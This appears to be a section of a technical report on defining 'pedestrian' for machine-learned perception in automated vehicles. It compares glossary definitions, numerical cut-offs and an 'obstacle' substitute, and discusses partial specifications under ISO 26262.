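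Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists supervaluationism, the degree theory of truth and the epistemic theory among the most popular responses to the paradox. They differ on whether a vague requirement can be "interpreted in only one way". Applying them to requirements is this report's inference, not a finding of these philosophical works.

Epistemicists hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. The second premise of the sorites argument is then false, because there is some frame at which the driver becomes a pedestrian. On this view the requirement has exactly one interpretation, and engineers who draw the line in different places are guessing at the same unknown fact. The requirement would be unambiguous but not fully verifiable, since no tester could find out the correct answer for frames near the boundary. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, the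 theory is controversial because it assumes that there is a fact of the matter in such cases. That assumption is hard to believe for "pedestrian", because it's unclear what could have fixed the boundary at one frame when nobody has ever chosen one.

Supervaluationists hold that a vague word can be made precise in many admissible ways. A statement is true if it is true under all of them, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. One admissible boundary for "pedestrian" might require both feet on the ground and another only one. If each boundary counts as an interpretation, a requirement that uses the word has many interpretations and fails the criterion of having only one. Suppose a component detects everyone in 3,000 encounters except four drivers who each had one foot on the ground and the other still in the car. It missed no pedestrians under the first boundary and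 four under the second, so the statement that it detected every pedestrian is neither true nor false.

This suggests testing "detect all pedestrians" on the loosest admissible boundary, because a component that reports everyone who counts as a pedestrian there fulfils the requirement on every boundary. But the project will probably also want few false alarms. If it requires the component to report all pedestrians and nothing else, no component can meet the requirement on every boundary when a driver has one foot out of the car. Reporting the driver violates it on a strict boundary, and not reporting the driver violates it on a loose one.

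Degree theorists hold that membership is graded, so "this is a pedestrian" may be true to degree 0.3 at frame 45 and 0.8 at frame 57. The encyclopedia illustrates a graded judgement of "tall" with a smooth curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, which gives 0.5 for someone 180 cm tall and about 0.84 for someone 185 cm tall. Those scores are probabilities, but degree theorists would treat them as degrees of truth. On this view, a requirement could have one interpretation if everyone used the same curve, but engineers are no more likely to agree on a curve than on a boundary. Fulfilment would also be a matter of degree, so whoever accepts the component would still have to choose a cut-off.

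A detector's score does not measure the degree to which someone is a pedestrian. The model may give 0.6 to a blurred figure who is certainly a pedestrian, because the image is poor, and also give 0.6 to a driver halfway out of a car in a sharp image. A better camera can reduce the first doubt but not the second, which is about whether the driver counts as a pedestrian.

### Does vagueness belong under ambiguity?

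Requirements researchers often group vagueness and ambiguity together. In slides for a 2007 course, Berry lists vagueness and generality in a taxonomy of requirements ambiguities. Berry and colleagues are more careful in their 2003 handbook, where they describe vagueness and generality as "closely related to ambiguity" and distinguish vagueness from generality by whether borderline cases exist. They call a requirement vague if it is unclear how to measure whether the system fulfils it, which puts "pedestrian" in the same group as "fast response time". The handbook covers vagueness but leaves out generality, because whether a general word causes trouble depends on what the writer and reader expect.

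Gervasi and colleagues warn against conflating vagueness with ambiguity, but they then list vague terms among their cases of ambiguity, and in their conclusion they call vagueness "a subtle variation of ambiguity". Their examples of vague terms, such as "minimal", "later" and "appropriate", include no category nouns. Nouns such as "people" and "thing" appear in a separate group of under-specified terms, but the difficulty there is generality, because the speaker has left out a detail that they could usually supply.

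Some linguists and philosophers would defend grouping vagueness with ambiguity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes lexical vagueness as a form of ambiguity, since a vague word has many precise interpretations. On this account, the interpretations of a vague word such as "tall" lie close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated.

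One of Gervasi and colleagues' interviews shows how vagueness can be mistaken for ambiguity. A customer who wanted software to sketch the floor plan of an apartment asked whether it would be possible to make adjustments "later". The analyst wondered whether this meant right after the sketch or once the customer had left the apartment. The researchers point out that "later" has one meaning that covers both, but it was too vague for the analyst, who picked two more precise times and treated them as the alternatives. Annotators could do the same with the driver getting out of the car. One team might require one foot on the ground and another both feet, and each might come to think that its own rule is what "pedestrian" means.

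For finding defects, then, the grouping does little harm. Berry and colleagues discuss a test in which ten people interpret the same sentence, and more than one interpretation suggests that the sentence is ambiguous. Given photographs to classify, ten people would reveal vagueness too. (The test has limits, since an eleventh reader might disagree. Berry and colleagues conclude that no specification is strictly unambiguous, and that a useful one is understood well enough by enough of the people who matter.)

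The grouping is misleading when it comes to repairing defects. A requirement's author can immediately tell a tester which sense of "pavement" they meant. But if the tester asks at which frame the driver becomes a pedestrian, the author has no earlier intention to consult and must make a new decision, which may not match the one the annotators made when they labelled the training data.

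## Whether a stricter definition can repair the requirement

If whoever writes the requirement has to decide when a driver getting out of a car becomes a pedestrian, it makes sense to do so in writing before anyone labels an image. The writer can define "pedestrian" more carefully in words, add a number such as a minimum height, or replace "pedestrian" with a broader word such as "obstacle". The revised requirement succeeds if its intended readers classify the hard cases alike, a tester can check whether the car meets it, and it still requires the car to detect the people the original was meant to protect.

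### From "a person going on foot" to "person"

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) start with a dictionary definition in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aviation, rail and car industries. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs, so they rewrite the requirement with "person". This includes wheelchair users, but they find the new word very ambiguous, and looking it up leads only to "human". They argue that continuing this way replaces one term with another "without ever reaching a fixed point".

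They add in a footnote that the dictionary wording could count as invalid, not only ambiguous. Invalid seems the better description, because "a person going on foot" clearly excludes someone in a wheelchair, whom a car must also not hit. "Person" is too broad. Drivers of nearby cars are persons, so a component that ignored them would violate a requirement to detect all persons within 10 metres.

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) gives a much stronger definition, which covers every person in a road except vehicle occupants and riders. This exclusion settles several hard cases. Someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian because they aren't riding it. A walker who has collapsed is also a pedestrian, and so is a motorcyclist thrown from the saddle, whom neither ordinary sense of "pedestrian" covers. A wheelchair user counts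 too, unless the wheelchair counts as a vehicle.

The remaining disputes are about what "road", "occupant" and "rider" mean. If "road" means only the carriageway, a child on the pavement who is about to step out is not a pedestrian. Readers may also disagree about whether a skateboarder is a rider. One more sentence in the glossary can settle each of these points. A driver getting out of a car is a harder case, because when it is unclear whether the driver is a pedestrian, it is also unclear whether the driver is still an occupant. Czarnecki and Salay offer the definition only as an example, and they put "conceptual uncertainty" first among seven sources of error in perception. By this they mean that stakeholders may interpret a definition differently, which affects both the scenes developers collect and the labels annotators give them.

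### An ontology built from books and tweets

Software engineers also use ontologies, which are larger glossaries that set out a field's concepts and the relations between them. In the position paper *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (2019), Rahimi, Guo and colleagues proposed extracting a "universally accepted benchmark" for concepts such as "pedestrian". Engineers could then check their training data and trained model against it for gaps.

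*A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian* (Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues, 2021) describes a semantic web that Rahimi and three others later built for "pedestrian". They had no document that defined the word, so they studied how people use it. They collected words that occur near "pedestrian" in digitised books, added related words from online dictionaries, and kept the 303 closest to "pedestrian" in meaning. They then gathered about 1.3 million tweets that combined "pedestrian" with one of these words and used software to extract subject-verb-object triples, such as "bus hit wheelchair". The resulting web has 78 entities and 339 relations.

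It was useful as a checklist. "Wheelchair" was prominent in the network, but the group found it missing from four of the five public datasets they checked. They added 608 images of wheelchair users to a standard detector's training data and tested the detector on 106 new ones. The share of its detections that were correct rose from 15% to 76%, and the share of labelled people it found rose from 87% to 94%. Some of the first gain probably came from a change in labelling, because the test labels used one box for person and chair together, which the original detector had not learned to draw. On ordinary images, the share of people found barely changed. A follow-up study by Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) also found that adding images chosen in this way met accuracy requirements better than brute-force machine learning.

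The network is much weaker as a definition. Its links record which words people use together, and an annotator cannot tell from "person rides bike" whether the rider is a pedestrian. Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues ask whether someone riding, carrying or standing on a bike is a pedestrian, and they treat this as a question on which people differ. They also consider any evaluation of the network's completeness inconclusive.

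*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) uses the ontology more precisely. It counts training data as complete if they include every concept that the ontology permits, and it uses the permitted combinations of concepts to divide the data into groups that don't overlap. The paper leaves open how detailed the ontology should be, but each added distinction multiplies the number of groups. Three ages, four postures, five mobility aids and four kinds of clothing make 240 groups, and distinguishing six kinds of carried object as well makes 1,440. The ontology can have separate groups for occupants and pedestrians, but someone still has to decide which group each frame of the driver belongs in.

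### When a chain of definitions does no harm

Salay and Czarnecki describe a more basic problem, using a definition by body parts. In slightly simplified notation, it reads:

Something is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, and the legs, arms and torso are connected.

They intend this only as a sufficient condition, since someone in a wheelchair or with one arm is a pedestrian too. Exact notation did not prevent a small error in their printed formula, though it makes the error easy to find. The formula, like the version above, requires a head but does not require it to be connected to the other parts, so a headless mannequin would pass if a separate head counted as one of its parts.

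Salay and Czarnecki call the deeper problem the grounding problem. To check an image against the formula, a program needs definitions of "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head", which are no easier to specify than "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki suggest replacing the words with a wire-frame model of the body, which a program can match against pixels. One existing method, the Deformable Part Model, does this for pedestrians, but developers still have to train it partly from examples.

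Whether the regress matters depends on who has to apply the definition. Every dictionary eventually defines words using other words that readers must already know, yet people can still use it. INCOSE asks for a requirement to have one interpretation among its intended audiences. If all the annotators, engineers and testers on a project agree about which things in their recordings are legs, a definition that ends in "leg" has one interpretation for them, even if none of them could define a leg. They can stop defining terms at any level where they agree.

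A program lacks this shared understanding, so anyone writing the detector by hand still faces the grounding problem. Delseny and colleagues similarly say that every non-mathematical definition has this weakness, but that it is most apparent when the gap between the concept and the data is wide, as it is between "human" and an image.

Even for human readers, defining a disputed word helps only if the words in the definition are disputed in fewer of the cases that the operational design domain contains. "Occupant" is disputed in exactly the same cases as "pedestrian", so using it in the definition doesn't help classify the driver. "Rider" works better, because adding one sentence about skateboards removes most of the disagreement.

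### A numerical cut-off

A number can settle cases that words leave open. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues) calls for explicit and concrete safety requirements to drive the assurance of pedestrian detectors, and a number is about as explicit as a requirement can get. The law has long used numbers for vague concepts. People become adults gradually, for example, but a voting age of 18 lets polling clerks determine who is old enough to vote.

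The same approach works for the driver. If the glossary counts someone leaving a vehicle as a pedestrian from the first frame in which a foot touches the ground, annotators should agree to within a frame or two, instead of differing by up to 30. The exact frame is somewhat arbitrary, but a rule that everyone applies is better here than letting each supplier choose its own frame within a range.

Other cut-offs exclude people a car could injure. Suppose the glossary counts only people who rise at least 80 cm above the road and have at least 30% of their body visible. The component may then ignore a crawling toddler or someone lying in the road, who rises perhaps 30 cm. The visibility limit also excludes some standing children. If two children stand behind a car bonnet 80 cm high, seen roughly from the side, a child 1.2 metres tall shows the top third of the body and counts, but a child 1.1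 metres tall shows 27% and does not, though a car would injure the smaller child at least as badly. A visibility limit is also hard to apply, because annotators have to estimate the size of the part they can't see.

A requirement can give everyone who applies it the same answer and still fail to protect the people it should. A tester could check "Report everything between 1.5 and 2 metres tall that moves at 1 to 2 metres per second" with a tape measure and a stopwatch, and it would satisfy the ISO/IEC/IEEE criteria for being unambiguous and verifiable. But it would leave out small children, most wheelchair users and anyone standing still, so it fails the standard's separate criterion of being correct.

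A list of categories can also be precise and wrong. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes nuScenes as one of the most widely used driving datasets. Its list of the categories that count as pedestrians when researchers score detectors includes adults, children, construction workers and police officers, but leaves out wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices. A detector can therefore get a perfect score without reporting any of those three. That may be reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a supplier who copied the list into a safety requirement would leave out the same categories.

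Cut-offs work best when they apply to the property that causes the harm. Czarnecki and Salay contrast minor road roughness, which affects only comfort, with big potholes, which affect safety. The size of a hole largely determines what it does to a wheel, so engineers can work out a limit for a given car and speed, as they can for kerb height. A person's height has no such connection with the harm, because being hit is dangerous whether the person is shorter or taller than 80 cm.

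The writer could instead choose a limit that excludes almost nobody. Salay and Czarnecki consider a rule that anything less than 8 feet tall (about 2.4 metres) is a pedestrian. Practically everyone meets it, but so do bins and parked cars. They consider it unrealistic to apply the rule to all objects, and would use it only as a fall-back when the trained detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence. A limit this loose has little to do with pedestrians, so the writer might as well choose a broader word.

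### Replacing "pedestrian" with "obstacle"

Salay and Czarnecki propose adding a "decision gate" to ISO 26262, at which the team assesses whether a safety requirement really needs machine learning. If a programmed component would be acceptable, the team must use one. If one component has to detect both pedestrians and obstacles, they suggest splitting off the obstacle requirement and programming that part. They would also let the team replace a requirement with a stronger one that the team can specify completely, as long as the vehicle still works acceptably.

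Replacing "pedestrian" with "obstacle" is attractive because every pedestrian is an obstacle. A component that detects all obstacles within 10 metres therefore detects all pedestrians within 10 metres, wherever the boundary of "pedestrian" lies. The skateboarder, the driver with one leg out of the door and the person lying on the ground may be borderline pedestrians, but they are clearly obstacles. The component should also detect the mannequin and the statue, since the car shouldn't hit them.

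Salay and Czarnecki give an exception. If the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles, the software has to identify which is a pedestrian. Such dilemmas must be rare, but elsewhere in the same report they give a more ordinary reason to identify pedestrians. Because a pedestrian may move unpredictably, the planning software can then drive more cautiously than it would near an object that only obeys simple physical laws.

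This second reason limits the repair considerably. Suppose a child steps off the kerb 5 metres in front of a car doing 33 km/h, which needs about 10 metres to stop. Detecting the child as an obstacle at that moment is too late. If the car had slowed to 15 km/h on detecting a child at the kerb, it could have stopped in a little over 3 metres. But a component that detects only obstacles can't distinguish the child from a post, and a car that slowed to 15 km/h for every post would be of little use.

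Salay and Czarnecki also describe a safety envelope, in which a programmed obstacle detector runs alongside a trained pedestrian classifier. Only the obstacle detector has a safety-critical role, and the classifier improves the car's behaviour within the limits the detector sets. This division of roles seems right for emergency braking on a slow shuttle. On a street with children at the kerb, slowing down in advance helps keep them safe, so the classifier has a safety-critical role too.

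### A plastic bag, steam and tall grass

"Obstacle" also has hard cases. A drifting plastic bag, steam from a manhole and tall grass leaning over the road can all reflect laser light back to a lidar sensor. If the glossary defines an obstacle as anything that produces such reflections, all three are unambiguously obstacles, and the car brakes for them. A driver following 8 metres behind at 33 km/h with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds travels almost 14 metres before braking and runs into the back of the car.

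The writer could instead define an obstacle as anything that would suffer or cause harm if the car hit it. This definition handles the bag and the steam correctly, but the software now needs something close to a category judgement to distinguish a bag from a stone of the same size. Grass is a harder case because the car can drive through it unless it hides a ditch or a person.

Combining sensors helps, as Salay and Czarnecki assume. Radar passes through steam and barely detects thin plastic, so a program could ignore anything that only the lidar detects. But people reflect radar much more weakly than cars do, so the same rule makes the program more likely to ignore a person.

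The writer therefore has to limit two kinds of error. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, distinguish objects that the system misses from "ghost objects" that it wrongly reports. They note that the draft of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to measure at least the rates of both errors. A broad definition of "obstacle" makes it easy to keep misses rare, but the car then stops more often for things that don't matter. Stopping for a bag delays a walking-pace shuttle on a hospital site by a few seconds.

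An obstacle detector also needs a height cut-off, below which it treats everything as road surface. A number works well here. With a 15 cm cut-off, the program would still report an adult lying down, whose chest is higher than that, and would ignore a flattened bag or a 2 cm lip at the kerb. This cut-off falls between things that matter and things that mostly don't, whereas the 80 cm limit had people on both sides of it.

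### What each repair costs

The table applies the three repairs to the hard cases. The glossary column uses only the definition by exclusion. The cut-off column adds the foot-on-the-ground rule and the limits of 80 cm and 30%. In the last column, an obstacle is anything the lidar registers above 15 cm.

| Case | Glossary entry | Numerical cut-off | "Obstacle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | Counts, unless a wheelchair is a vehicle | Same as the glossary entry | Counts |
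| Skateboarder | Depends on "rider" | Depends on "rider" | Counts |
| Person pushing a bicycle | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Driver half out of a car | Unsettled | Counts once a foot touches the ground | Counts, perhaps as part of the car |
| Person lying in the road | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Mannequin or statue | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Bag, steam, tall grass | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts, mostly wrongly |

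Of the three, the numerical limits come closest to fully meeting the criteria of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, at least for the quantities they govern. They also sacrifice the most correctness, because the people they exclude are in as much danger as those they include. The foot-on-the-ground rule is an exception, since it only fixes a moment in a short movement and can err on the early side.

A glossary entry can define a pedestrian by exclusion, as a person on the road who is neither an occupant nor a rider. This definition is unambiguous in nearly all the cases that project staff will encounter, and a tester can verify it in those cases. It loses little correctness if the entry also states that "road" includes the pavement and that wheelchair users and skateboarders are neither occupants nor riders. People outside the project may still read it differently, and the entry will need new sentences to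 cover new devices.

"Obstacle" is the only repair that satisfies both criteria for every person on the road, but it causes more false alarms and doesn't suit functions that have to treat people differently from posts. A project could reasonably use "obstacle", with a height limit, for emergency braking, and keep "pedestrian", with the glossary entry and the foot rule, for predicting what people will do next. Readers could then apply the definition of "pedestrian" to almost every photograph, but engineers still couldn't turn it into a program.

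## The argument that perception can only be partly specified

Engineers who can't turn a definition of "pedestrian" into a program usually train a model on labelled examples instead. This leaves testers with little to check against in part of the V-model. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, described this problem in 2012, a year after the first edition of ISO 26262. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki connected the problem to human categories and proposed what engineers could write in place of a complete specification.

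### A gap in the chain of requirements

Spanfelner and colleagues treat each level of the V as a model that maps inputs to outputs. To get from one level to the next, engineers also rely on what they know or assume about the world. For example, if they refine the safety goal "prevent unintended emergency braking" into "do not brake unless the sensors detect an obstacle", they assume that "unintended" means braking without an obstacle.

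Such an assumption can be wrong even if it leads to a complete specification. Airbag designers use a certain acceleration to represent an accident. In a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009, a pothole caused the same acceleration, and the airbag went off and caused an accident. The designers had specified the airbag's behaviour completely, and no programming error was to blame.

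In object recognition, the engineers' knowledge is itself incomplete. They assume that every image has a correct classification, but they have the classification only for samples. Spanfelner and colleagues call such a model "underspecified". The engineers pick a general-purpose function, such as a neural network, and adjust its parameters until it fits the samples, but it may still misclassify other images. For example, a straight line can fit a few samples from a sine curve well, but no straight line follows the whole curve.

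In the pedestrian example, the technical requirement is that the perception component send the braking function the position of every pedestrian within 10 metres. The instructions that programmers can work from describe a network's layers and a training algorithm, but don't mention pedestrians. With labelled pictures of dogs, the same code would produce a dog detector. The software becomes specific to pedestrians only when training adjusts its parameters, after much of it already exists. Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that "only the sample data serve as a partial specification" for the software.

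The gap also weakens the tests. Module and integration tests compare software with its requirements, so here they can show only that programmers built the general-purpose network and the learning algorithm correctly. Testing every untrained neuron shows that each one computes its output correctly, but not that the trained network finds pedestrians. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a related problem with test coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run. Every neuron is active to some degree on every input, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

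A detector that reproduces all the sample labels fulfils this partial specification, whatever it does with other images. Engineers have to test the trained system to find out whether the vehicle meets its safety goal. Spanfelner and colleagues propose agreeing beforehand on an acceptable rate of violations.

### The argument step by step

Salay and Czarnecki build on this analysis. Their argument runs as follows:

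1. In a process like that of ISO 26262, engineers need a complete specification at each level, one that settles the correct output for every input, so that they can check the next level against it.
2. Human categories such as "pedestrian" have no complete set of necessary and sufficient conditions.
3. A vehicle that drives among people has to perceive such categories.
4. So engineers cannot completely specify part of the vehicle's perception, and the process breaks down there.

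The need for completeness comes more from the purpose of the V-model than from its wording. One ISO 26262 clause that Salay and Czarnecki examine requires a description of each software unit "to the level of detail necessary for their implementation". Developers can train a network without a definition of "pedestrian", so a supplier could argue that the clause doesn't require one. But then testers would have no expected results to compare the network's outputs with. Spanfelner and colleagues argue more generally that engineers can verify a system only for inputs to which its description assigns an output. Bezzecchi and colleagues find a similar assumption in aviation standards.

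The claim about human categories is harder to assess. Salay and Czarnecki cite a 2006 psychology article by Rouder and Ratcliff that compares theories in which people classify things by rules with theories in which they compare them with remembered examples. This is evidence about how people classify, which doesn't settle what a committee can write down. A glossary can define "pedestrian" well enough for annotators to classify almost every photograph. A better reason to believe the claim is that nobody has managed to state the conditions for being a pedestrian in terms a program can measure. The conditions are inadequate for human readers mainly in borderline cases, but for a program they are inadequate in almost every case.

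Engineers sometimes give a different reason why a specification must be incomplete. According to *PCICF*, specifying all combinations of pedestrians is impossible. But having too many combinations to list doesn't by itself rule out a complete specification. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal in every position, even though nobody can list all the positions.

Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, raise a more serious difficulty about the inputs. Anything physically possible can happen on a road, so nobody can describe every situation a vehicle may meet. A finite description of the operational design domain must therefore leave out situations judged irrelevant. For example, the designers of a motorway function might leave out pedestrians because the law bans them from motorways, and a perfect definition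 of "pedestrian" wouldn't correct that omission.

Whether a vehicle has to perceive human categories depends on the function, as the comparison with "obstacle" showed. Salay and Czarnecki also note that if only the position of an object's bounding box is safety-critical, developers needn't be as rigorous about its class name.

Some trained models can have complete specifications, which is consistent with the argument. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Engineers can presumably run the original algorithm to get the expected answer for any input, so they have a complete specification for the network. No such algorithm exists for recognising pedestrians, and the need to recognise them is a large part of why developers turn to training.

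### What counts as a partial specification

For Salay and Czarnecki, a partial specification is a constraint in a formal language that all input-output pairs must satisfy, including pairs for inputs that nobody has collected. Let F be the function that the component should compute. The specification then consists of a precondition and a postcondition:

> For every input x: if x satisfies the precondition, then the pair (x, F(x)) satisfies the postcondition.

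The precondition determines which inputs are legal. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial specification allows one or more. For example, "the output multiplied by itself equals the input" is a partial specification of the square root, because it allows both 3 and −3 for the input 9. Adding "the output is not negative" makes it complete.

A specification for a yes-or-no classifier can include sufficient and necessary conditions. The classifier must answer yes if an input meets a sufficient condition and no if it fails a necessary one. The specification leaves the answer open for any input that meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one.

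Read literally, this definition would also admit a dataset, because "For each of these 50,000 images, the output is the attached label" is a constraint that leaves all other images open. Salay and Czarnecki exclude datasets by also requiring that a specification be an abstraction of a large and possibly infinite set of cases, and that it have an exact formal meaning. People must be able to grasp its limits, and software must be able to draw inferences from it. A list of labelled images is not an abstraction, so Spanfelner and colleagues use "partial specification" for something that Salay and Czarnecki would not accept as a specification.

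### Two conditions for a pedestrian

Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition is the definition by body parts discussed earlier, with the added requirement that the figure is standing. Their necessary condition is the height limit of 8 feet (2.44 metres), also discussed earlier. The table applies both conditions to a range of objects.

| Object | Body parts and posture | Under 8 feet | Required answer |
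|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking | Meets | Meets | Yes, correctly |
| Wheelchair user | Fails | Meets | Open |
| Bin | Fails | Meets | Open |
| Lorry 4 metres tall | Fails | Fails | No, correctly |
| Life-size statue | Meets | Meets | Yes, wrongly |
| Child on an adult's shoulders, arm raised | Unclear | Fails | No, wrongly |
| Statue 3 metres tall | Meets | Fails | Both yes and no |

If a child sits on an adult's shoulders, 1.55 metres above the ground, and the child's head is 0.65 metres higher, the pair is 2.2 metres tall. This meets the height condition, but a raised arm takes them past the 2.44-metre limit. If the sensors treat the two as one object, the condition then excludes two people whom the car must not hit. People on stilts can also exceed the limit, and a few very tall people have exceeded it.

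The 3-metre statue makes the two conditions inconsistent, because no function can return both yes and no for the same input. Engineers could resolve this by adding the height limit to the sufficient condition. More generally, Salay and Czarnecki say only that an object meeting the first condition is a pedestrian "with high" likelihood, and they hedge the height condition in the same way, but their formal definition allows no exceptions.

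This matters in one of the designs they propose, the "gated architecture", where a programmed version of the partial specification classifies whatever it can and only the remaining inputs go to the trained model. They justify this design by arguing that the partial specification is reliable wherever it applies. With the 8-foot condition, however, the program would reject the adult and child before they reached the trained model. A project should therefore be more careful about letting a gate reject inputs than accept them, because wrongly rejecting people may kill them, while wrongly accepting a statue may cause unnecessary braking.

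Salay and Czarnecki want the strongest partial specification, the one that leaves the least for machine learning to settle. But a stronger condition is more likely to have exceptions. Raising the height limit to 3 metres weakens the condition so that the adult and child meet it, but more vans and road signs then meet it too. The conditions also differ in how easy they are to check. A lidar can measure height, but height alone can't distinguish a child from a bin. The condition on body parts settles many more cases, but a program can't check it without definitions of "leg" and "arm", which leads to the regress described earlier.

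### Constraints that don't need the right answer

Engineers can also specify how an output should respond to changes in the input. An invariant is a change g that leaves the output the same, so that F(g(x)) = F(x) for every input x. An equivariant pairs a change in the input with a matching change in the output, so that F(g(x)) = g′(F(x)). For example, if a camera image of a pedestrian is shifted one pixel to the right, a classifier should still report a pedestrian (an invariant), and a detector that draws boxes should move the box one pixel to the right (an equivariant). Salay and Czarnecki also suggest invariance to snow, lighting, season and clutter.

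Invariants also need limits. If the one-pixel rule held for every image, applying it 1,920 times to an image 1,920 pixels wide would move the pedestrian out of the picture, but the classifier would still have to report a pedestrian. The engineers therefore need a precondition, such as that the whole figure stays in view. They also have to limit the amount of added snow, since enough snow hides anyone.

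Invariants are useful because a tester can check them without knowing the right answer. Nobody can say for certain whether a detector should report a driver who is halfway out of a car. But if it reports the driver in one image and not in a copy with a little snow added, it has violated the invariant. A tester can therefore find faults even among borderline cases. However, a detector that never reports anyone satisfies every invariant, so the project also needs conditions or labels that require it to report some people.

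*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* also lists looser kinds of constraint. A probabilistic constraint might describe the distribution of pedestrians' heights. A single pedestrian 1.1 metres tall wouldn't violate it, but 10,000 labelled pedestrians with none under 1.2 metres would show that the dataset lacks small children. Contextual constraints use the surroundings, for example by ruling out pedestrians in shop windows, where the figure may be a mannequin. That rule would help prevent some false alarms, but a program might also reject a person standing behind the glass of a bus shelter.

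Real projects tend to write such constraints in words. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, requires the component to identify pedestrians within 50 metres regardless of size, appearance and upright pose. These requirements resemble invariants, but a tester can't check "regardless of appearance" until someone lists which changes in appearance count. The developers limited the pose requirement to upright poses and state that they did not design the system for people sitting or lying on the road. This makes the requirement more definite but leaves those people unprotected by it.

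### How the missing specification affects ISO 26262

The percentages that Salay and Czarnecki give for the ISO 26262 methods that remain usable come from a weighted score. For each ASIL a, they computed

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a),

where both sums run over all methods m of the given type. C(m) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 otherwise. R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it.

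The standard's four methods for handling software errors show how the weights work. At ASIL D, two of them are recommended and two highly recommended, so the weights add up to 6. If only the two highly recommended methods remained usable, the score would be 4/6, or 0.67, even though half the methods had gone. These are the averages over the four ASILs, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
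|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 0.50 (0.00) | 0.52 (0.03) |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 0.26 (0.01) | 0.97 (0.01) |

The standard deviations are small, so the ASIL makes little difference.

Half the verification methods can still be used without a specification, partly because people can recognise pedestrians themselves. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a reviewer who could read a detector's logic would spot bad logic without a written definition of a pedestrian. For example, a reviewer would object if a detector relied on the average brightness of the image, even if brightness predicted pedestrians well in the training data.

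The scores don't cover partial specifications, since C(m) can only be 0 or 1. According to Salay and Czarnecki, testers can use requirements-based tests for whatever a partial specification covers, so it should restore some of the lost testing methods, and a stronger one should restore more. A partial specification would help less with verification, where even a complete specification leaves only 26% of the methods usable if nobody can read the implementation.

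### The amended requirement

ISO 26262 requires software safety requirements to cover every software function whose failure could violate a technical safety requirement. Salay and Czarnecki keep this rule but add that the requirements for a trained component must include the strongest partial specification of its behaviour and a specification of the dataset for training, validation and testing. They also amend the verification rule so that engineers must show adequate coverage of the possible inputs, which is intended to compensate for the incomplete specification.

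In the example, the behavioural part might require the component to report every standing figure with the listed body parts within 10 metres, and to give the same answer when someone adds light snow to the image. The dataset part would describe which recordings the project needs. Czarnecki and Salay list features a specification for pedestrian detection should cover, including pose, activity, lighting, clothing, how much of the person is hidden and how crowded the street is.

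Salay and Czarnecki want higher-risk inputs to be better represented in the dataset. If children at dusk make up 0.2% of encounters, a project might make them 5% of its recordings. Engineers would then need to reweight the test results to match the frequencies on the road before estimating how often the component fails in use.

A weakness of the amended rule is that nobody has a reliable way to write the dataset part. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that specifying training data remains an open challenge, and that high-level requirements are hard to translate into data requirements with current techniques. The rule therefore replaces part of the difficulty of defining "pedestrian" with the difficulty of defining "adequate coverage".

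Partial specifications are useful at several stages of development:

| Stage | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check recordings or generate new ones | Add snow to a labelled image and keep its label |
| Choice of model | Prefer a model with the constraint built in | Use a convolutional network, which treats all positions in an image alike |
| Training | Penalise violations | Add a penalty when the answers for an image and its shifted copy differ |
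| Verification | Check the trained model | Search for a shift that changes the answer |
| Operation | Check outputs while driving | Flag a reported pedestrian who is 3 metres tall |

At the data stage, such constraints supply labels only for new cases whose labels follow automatically from known ones, such as a labelled pedestrian with snow added. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish these from all other new cases. For example, adding snow to existing recordings can't produce a person on a skateboard if none of them shows one.

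During operation, a monitor that checks only the height limit can catch a false report but not a missed pedestrian, because the detector has reported nothing to measure. To catch a miss, the monitor would have to recognise some pedestrians itself. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) recommends that when a model fails a check, the team either revise the requirement or add a procedure outside the model to handle the case.

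### Whether a dataset can fill the gap

Salay and Czarnecki reject a training set as a substitute for a specification, mainly because it is finite. Delseny and colleagues, by contrast, argue that data may sometimes be the only way to specify the intended function, so engineers must treat the dataset as part of the system specification. It should therefore at least meet the quality criteria for ordinary specifications, including correctness, completeness and consistency.

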